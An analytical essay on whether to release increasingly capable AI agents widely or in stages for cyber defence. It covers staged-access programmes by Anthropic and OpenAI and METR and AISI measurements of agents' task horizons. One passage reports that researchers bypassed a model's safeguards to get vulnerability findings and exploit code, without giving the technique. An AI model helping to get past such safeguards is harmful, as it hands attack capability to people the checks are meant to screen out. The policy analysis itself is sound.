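### Quick attackers and slow defenders

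Slow average adoption can hide a few very fast adopters. If a new agent does 2% of office work after a year, economists will rightly call its spread gradual, but a hundred gangs may have used it since the first week. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted the reply in May, accepts that AI has so far affected jobs slowly. He doubts that this is much evidence about safety, because new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* even disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

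Narayanan and Kapoor answer Thompson by returning to the early internet. They grant that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage. Defenders then caught up. This is a fair precedent for harms that people can repair, such as an outage at a shopping site that can be back online the next day. It is a much weaker one for a pathogen, or for a power cut long enough to kill hospital patients.

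Slow adoption also weakens the case for wide access, because the procurement rules and old equipment that keep a hospital from replacing its staff with agents also keep it from installing better defences. The slower organisations change, the longer a quick attacker has an advantage over them. This seems to me the biggest difficulty for the view. Slow diffusion can't solve it, so the answer has to be faster defence.

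### What would change their policy

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor revised their view of what agents can do. That April, they and colleagues reported a test in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review process. It made two errors, one of which needed human help. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. They warned Apple a month before publishing, because its app store might soon receive thousands of such submissions. In May, they criticised Google for withholding the evidence behind its claim that agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, but noted that reliability has improved much more slowly than capability.

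None of this led them to favour restriction, and they name no growth rate that would. The signs they give that would count against their view concern what AI does in the world. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect much faster change, they agreed that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and cheaper. They have also said they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

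Narayanan has mentioned smaller developments that would change his mind. In *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asks him about AI that makes decisions and moves significant sums of money, and he replies that this would "substantially change" his views. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* reports that Narayanan would also reconsider if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. High test scores would not have the same effect, because he and Kapoor already expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and they think such tests are weak evidence of performance at work.

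The condition is more direct for cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that restricting tools for finding flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed, and they advised governments to be ready to change course. They did not say how large a change would be enough to justify restrictions.

Even if capability becomes harm slowly, the growth rate matters because defences take time to install. If a hospital needs a year to install a new defence, the best agents' time horizon grows about 3.3-fold in that year at a doubling time of seven months, and about tenfold at 3.6 months. By the time the defence is ready, it has to stop a much more capable attacker than the one it was designed for.

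## The case for releasing in stages while defences improve

Supporters of staged release agree with Amodei that strong agents could help people do great harm, and with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can limit a capability to a few people for long. They want developers to give a new model to defenders first, so they can prepare before everyone else gets similar capabilities.

### Toner's adaptation buffers

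Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. Toner accepts that terrorists will probably try to use AI and that a single attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks trying to keep the technology from them indefinitely is a mistake.

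Toner's main reason is that matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, even though training the best model gets more expensive every year. A government that only wants to follow the most advanced systems can watch a few very large computing clusters. If it wants to stop AI from helping a novice hack the power grid, it has to restrict that skill wherever it appears, on ever cheaper hardware. She writes that a task often moves from a world-class cluster to a gaming chip within a couple of years. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective, and inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

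Toner thinks many supporters of open models stop at this point, which leaves the danger unaddressed. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the period between a capability's appearance in the best models and its spread to everyone. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the new AI abilities into common security software, and plan how to recover from large attacks. Against biological weapons, they could screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Much of the work on her list doesn't involve AI.

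She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities before they arrive. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had pointed out a year before Toner, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged society to adapt as well, through measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For example, against a gang that locks hospital records for ransom, a ban on paying ransoms might discourage attempts, patched software would make them fail more often, and good backups would limit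 the damage. These measures lower a, s and D respectively in the formula for the largest safe user group, so more people could safely have the same agent.

To release a model in stages, a developer has to keep control of the weights, because publishing them gives every group access at once. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) described an emerging practice in which developers keep that control by letting people use an AI system without handing it over. The developer has to limit what users can do with the system and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane concluded that this works best when the model runs in the cloud.

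### Comparing the lag with the time defenders need

The diffusion lag, L, is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in models that anyone can use without checks. If defenders need time T to prepare for that capability, staged release fully succeeds only if L is at least T.

For a given lag, faster growth widens the gap between the best agents and the freely available ones. If the freely available agents are L months behind and time horizons double every d months, their time horizon is 2^(−L/d) times the leading one. With a lag of eight months and a doubling time of four, they are two doublings behind, so when the best agents can do 40-hour tasks, attackers without special access have agents that can do 10-hour tasks. With a doubling time of seven months, the attackers' agents could do tasks of about 18 hours. Faster growth therefore gives defenders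 a bigger advantage in tools, as long as they have access to the best agents and can use them.

Faster growth leaves late defenders further behind. If defenders start preparing for today's leading agent, with time horizon H, on the day it appears and finish T months later, freely available agents will by then have a horizon of H × 2^((T−L)/d). Here d is the doubling time in months, and L is how many months freely available agents lag behind the leading ones. The table assumes a lag of eight months.

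| Time defenders need | Free agents' horizon when defences are ready, 4-month doubling | The same, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 H | 0.8 H |
| 12 months | 2 H | 1.5 H |
| 24 months | 16 H | 4.9 H |

Defenders who need six months are ready in time at either growth rate. A hospital that needs a year is four months late, and by then attackers have agents with at least one and a half times the horizon it prepared for. If the hospital needs two years, how unprepared it is depends heavily on the growth rate.

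Steep growth also makes defenders' jobs overlap. If each doubling brought a new danger that took a year to prepare for, defenders would be working on three at once with a four-month doubling time, and on fewer than two with a seven-month one. Toner similarly doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

The lag starts when the capability first appears, so a defender who gets access three months later has three months less to prepare. The order in which organisations get a model therefore affects how well each is protected.

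### The first recipients of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview with restricted access, alongside a programme to secure important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The 11 outside launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had no plans to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of similar strength once it had better safeguards.

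Anthropic chose these organisations itself, picking partners whose systems make up a very large share of what attackers around the world could target. This is a sensible way to use a short head start, since a repair to Linux or Windows can protect millions of organisations that never use the model. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

But the first group left out many organisations that people depend on. All 11 launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented. It added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity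 agency, also received access.

Anthropic now gave a clearer criterion for partners, that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet its security requirements. A small town's water company is unlikely to qualify, although its customers need protection too. Anthropic had about 200 partners, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

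### Fable 5 and the June suspension

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the safeguards were ready. Its main evidence was that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user act as if the safeguards were absent, and had found none. However, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

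Fable 5's filter passed requests on sensitive topics, including cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. The public got the general abilities of a Mythos-class model after a nine-week wait, but still not its hacking skills. From then on, Anthropic withheld particular abilities while selling the rest.

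Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, as Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

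On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's published criteria in April had included nothing similar.

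### From a partner list to applications

In August, Anthropic opened Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders through other companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. In October, it moved the Glasswing partners into an enlarged *Cyber Verification Program* with three tiers.

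| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

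An individual applying for Defense Access has to show a government photo ID and describe their security work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier. People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply at all.

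In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organisations to accepting applications from any paying customer who does security work and can prove who they are. It can still refuse applicants, but they can now see what they need to provide.

### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI relied on verification from the start. In April, while expanding its programme to thousands of individuals, it wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. But it kept its most permissive models for a smaller group, so the two companies differed less in practice than this suggests.

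*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates OpenAI's levels of access with a request for code that exploits a publicly known flaw, which a defender might need to check a repair. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. The version for verified defenders writes the code but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the code and attempts to run it against the site. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. It had trained the model mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

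In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that used requests for advanced attack techniques. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red completed 95%. Blue removes filters that get in the way of everyday defensive work, but a defender who needs a working exploit chain must have access to Red.

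In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and slowed the model's development and release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of testers would get the advanced security abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers.

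When Astra came out on 3 September, selected Daybreak organisations got it immediately, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Vetted users therefore had only a few days' head start with the general model. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even this delay annoyed customers, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. A developer that holds a model back for months faces much more of this pressure and loses sales in the meantime.

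### Who decides which organisations get protected

Supporters of wide access object that private companies are choosing whom to protect. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. The AI companies profit from this arrangement because they can sell a dangerous model to approved customers while keeping it from others. Defenders without approval may get less help than the public model's reputation suggests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates.

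The companies have answered part of this objection by publishing rules and subsidising poorer defenders. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with few security resources, starting in the United States. OpenAI also promised every verified US government body half-price access to Daybreak Blue. The first Glasswing list missed organisations like these, and they got help about five months later, which is a large part of an eight-month lag.

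Publishing the rules still leaves open who should write them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In April, it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. After the June suspension, it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a process would limit the power of both the companies and the officials whose order stopped Fable 5 immediately. It would also be slower, which matters because there is little time to spare in a staged release.

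### Whether a few months are enough

Those who favour restriction make the opposite objection, that the head start is too short. Anthropic's estimates support this. In April, it wrote that defending the world's computer systems might take years. In June, it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. If both estimates are right, L is shorter than T for defending the world's systems as a whole.

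Early access also speeds up only some of the work. Anthropic says that flaws are now found faster than people can confirm, report and patch them. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. She also accepts that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still prefers her approach because she expects indefinite restriction to fail anyway. She adds that many people who call for nonproliferation turn out, when pressed, to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

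A head start also helps when it is too short for defenders to secure all their systems. If that work takes 12 months at a steady pace, an eight-month head start lets them finish two-thirds of it. If they begin with the systems where an attack would do the most damage, they prevent more than two-thirds of the harm. This is the best argument for Anthropic's choice of partners in April. But securing those systems first leaves a small hospital in the last third still exposed when the head start ends.

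Developers can try to lengthen the lag before a capability spreads. For example, Fable 5 has a filter meant to stop rivals from training a similar model on its answers and releasing that model without safeguards. Holding back a release helps less than it seems to, because it works only until another developer publishes a model with the same capability.

Defenders could also start earlier if researchers could warn them before a dangerous capability appeared. With six months' warning and an eight-month lag, they would have 14 months, enough for the hospital that needs a year. But such warnings are hard to give when the capability is a side effect of general progress, as it was with Mythos Preview.

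## How steep the measured growth is and where ten more years would lead

To warn defenders about a capability before it appears, forecasters need to know how fast agents are improving. Many start from METR's chart of time horizons. A trend line through all the leading models since 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, while a line through recent ones gives less than four. Ten years of growth at the faster rate would produce a time horizon too long to be a meaningful task length.

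### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a trend to the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR timed people on the 228 tasks it used until this autumn. About four engineers typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable times, so it relies on an expert's figure.

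METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where

- p is the chance that the model succeeds
- t is the time the task takes a person
- α is higher for more capable models
- β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, which gives t = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

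A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours, whose odds of success halve each time task length doubles, would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A model with a smaller β would have a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two horizons.

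METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. If the line rises by a quarter of a doubling per month, the doubling time is four months. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force them onto a line. For models released up to March 2025, METR also tried steady growth by the same number of minutes each year and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

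The trend should be estimated from many models because any two can mislead. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. Those two models alone would suggest a doubling time of two months.

### Why the estimate fell from seven months to under four

The seven-month figure comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which covered six years of models. The best models at the time could do some tasks that take experts hours, but they were reliable only on tasks that take experts up to a few minutes.

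In January 2026, METR retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks and published the results in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, with a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. But the doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days, or 2.9 months, for models released since 2024.

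Part of this speed came from the new tasks. On the old ones, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4, an early point on the trend line, by 57% and raised that of GPT-5, a late point, by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new set better overall, but the change shows how much the slope depends on which tasks the testers pick.

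By November, the best models could do nearly everything in that set, so Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer. Faisal gives the resulting doubling time as 3.6 months and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can do tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The models reached about 40 hours a month before the year ended.

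November's figure is slower than the 2.9 months METR had already found for models since 2024, although the two estimates use different tasks. It therefore does not show that growth sped up again in 2026, but it does suggest that the fast pace of recent years continued on longer tasks, where a slowdown would have been easiest to see.

### Tasks that no program can score

Nearly all of these results come from tasks that a computer can score. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

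METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

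The models are getting better at this kind of work too. METR rates recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

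Models still lack the kind of judgment an agent would need to set a company's research strategy. This weakness is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent needs much less of that judgment to break into a server, where a program can check whether the agent got in.

### The British measurements of hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that skill directly. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. To compare models over time, AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

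In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The tasks are now too easy to settle this. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit is also low for a serious attempt, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks. The published horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same models.

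The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

| Estimate | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
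| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Software, with longer tasks | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to that date | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

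The agreement between METR and AISI is weaker evidence than it looks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but a critic writing in Transformer argues that the tests behind those trends have the same faults as METR's own: their creators often guessed how long people would take, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard to do well on them. The first complaint also applies to AISI, which timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and has few timings for the six longest. AISI's hacking tasks still add some independent evidence, because AISI chose them and estimated their length separately.

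### Ten years from a 16-hour task

This projection cautiously assumes that the leading agents' 50% horizon in 2026 is 16 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with the tasks it then had, and the November estimate was a working week, or 40 hours. A work-year in the table is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Horizon in 2036 | Time until a 2,000-hour task |
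|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 | 512 hours | 167 months |
| 12 months | 10 | About 8 work-years | 84 months |
| 7 months | 17 | About 1,160 work-years | 49 months |
| 3.6 months | 33 | About 87 million work-years | 25 months |

In the slowest case, an agent in 2036 could succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled engineer about three months. In the 12-month case, it could do a project that takes one person eight years, such as writing a large piece of specialised software.

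The bottom two figures are too large to be the lengths of real tasks. A person's whole career is about 80,000 hours, or 40 work-years, so nobody could time an expert on anything longer. People finish projects that take 1,000 work-years by dividing the work among many people, and METR doesn't count easily divisible work as one long task. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would pass a full career after about seven years, and at 3.6 months after less than four. Beyond that point, a larger horizon can only mean that task length no longer limits the agent, just as there is no obvious limit to how long a task a person can do if they keep noticing and correcting mistakes.

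The last column is more useful because a year's work, about 2,000 hours, is still something people do. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes almost exactly seven doublings, so agents would reach a 2,000-hour task within the decade if the doubling time is under about 17 months. If the starting point is 40 hours, the limit rises to about 21 months.

The slowest doubling time estimated by METR or AISI is eight months, and agents would miss the 2,000-hour mark only if growth over the decade averaged less than half that speed. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would pass the mark by early 2029, so the present pace would not have to last ten years. METR estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. The leading models have since reached 16 hours, which is nearly eight doublings in roughly three years. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about seven more.

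All this assumes that longer tasks get harder for agents in the same way that shorter ones did. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect that. Tasks in some range between 30 and 2,000 hours might be unusually easy, and agents would then progress through that range quickly. Tasks in another range might require something that agents can't yet do, such as remembering the reasons for a decision made months earlier, and growth could stall there.

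We can't tell which from the existing data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit METR's results equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ widely. The trend might also change if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### How wrong the measurements could be

Mistakes about the length of today's horizon matter much less than mistakes about how fast it grows. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimates, each date in the table would move back by one doubling time, or 3.6 months in the fastest case. If the doubling time were 24 months rather than 3.6, agents would reach 2,000-hour tasks nearly 12 years later.

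METR's estimates for the newest models are imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66, which covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Cotra herself doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimates also depend on how the curves are fitted. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the fitting, and some recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress.

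METR treats the time humans take on each task as known exactly, even if it comes from a few attempts or from an estimate, and ignores failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation with these uncertainties included to see how much error they cause.

- Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task is harder than it looks if some of the experts gave up.
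- A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version.

A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates in the table by about four months at the fastest rate and about eight at a seven-month doubling time. The doubling time hardly changes, because an error that lengthens every task by the same factor raises the whole trend line without affecting its slope.

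METR may be underestimating how fast horizons grow. It may have given its hardest tasks to its best engineers, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

The Berkeley reanalysis found a different problem. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, the assumption roughly held for most task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the chart.

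This mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were state of the art a few years ago. It suggests that some of the early growth was easier than it looked, so it gives no reason to think that recent progress is exaggerated. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that isn't in hours. When they rescaled these scores, the results matched METR's chart almost exactly. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth.

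A more basic problem is that capability has no natural unit. Hours are convenient, but an agent with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable or twice as dangerous. If we count doublings instead of hours, the same agents gain about three units a year, which we could reasonably call steady progress. The agents can do the same things whichever unit we use, so exponential growth in hours is not by itself evidence that harm will grow exponentially too.

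### Tests compared with work inside the companies

The largest doubts are about the tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it. In November, two AI companies' records made it possible to compare automatically scored tests with everyday research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's tests, by contrast, the best models succeeded about half the time at tasks more than ten times as long.

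The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at 80% success, using data from OpenAI and Google. He estimated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, because METR had not measured all of them. For the same models, his test-based estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. His estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

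Naam's numbers probably overstate the gap. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, and it looks high compared with METR's later estimate of a working week at 50% success. On the invented curve described earlier, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would be 10 hours at 80%, which is still 50 times OpenAI's figure, though not 133 times.

Critics have also suggested that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which could matter a lot at 80% success. If 15% of the requests contradict themselves or depend on files that don't exist, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Even on METR's own tasks, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because METR fits one simple curve to both short and long tasks (METR, 2026).

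Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If he is right, the widening matters more than the size of the gap, because it would mean the doubling time is longer than forecast.

In OpenAI's other figures, by contrast, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which nearly tripled the odds of success. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, as on the invented curve, that is equivalent to about 1.5 doublings in task length, or one every 4.6 months, close to METR's and AISI's recent estimates. Both results could be true if most of the improvement came before June, or if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

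Even from Naam's low starting point, agents could improve greatly by 2036. Going from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours takes a little over 13 doublings. That would take about four years at 3.6 months per doubling, nearly eight years at seven months, and more than 13 years at 12 months. With any doubling time under nine months, agents would be able to complete a year's ordinary research work four times out of five by 2036. The doubling times measured since 2023 are well under nine months. But if growth on everyday work is much slower than on tests, as Naam believes, agents will not reach that level by 2036, and the 24-month row of the table is a better guide.

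Agents have improved at paid freelance work much faster than his account would suggest. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though the projects were not designed for automatic scoring.

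Agents still fail on most of the projects. The index doesn't measure task length, so we can't calculate a doubling time from it. A freelancer's job usually comes with a written brief, whereas a request inside OpenAI may depend on code and habits its staff have built up over years. That difference helps explain how agents can do so well on one kind of real work and so badly on another. The freelancer is probably the better comparison for judging misuse, because an outside attacker also starts without inside knowledge of the system.

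## Why forecasters disagree about whether growth will speed up or slow down

Time horizons could double faster each year if AI agents take over the research that improves them, or more slowly if money, electricity or suitable training tasks run short. Forecasters who accept METR's measurements of past growth still disagree about which is more likely. In November 2026, one well-known group came to expect that during 2027 an AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI.

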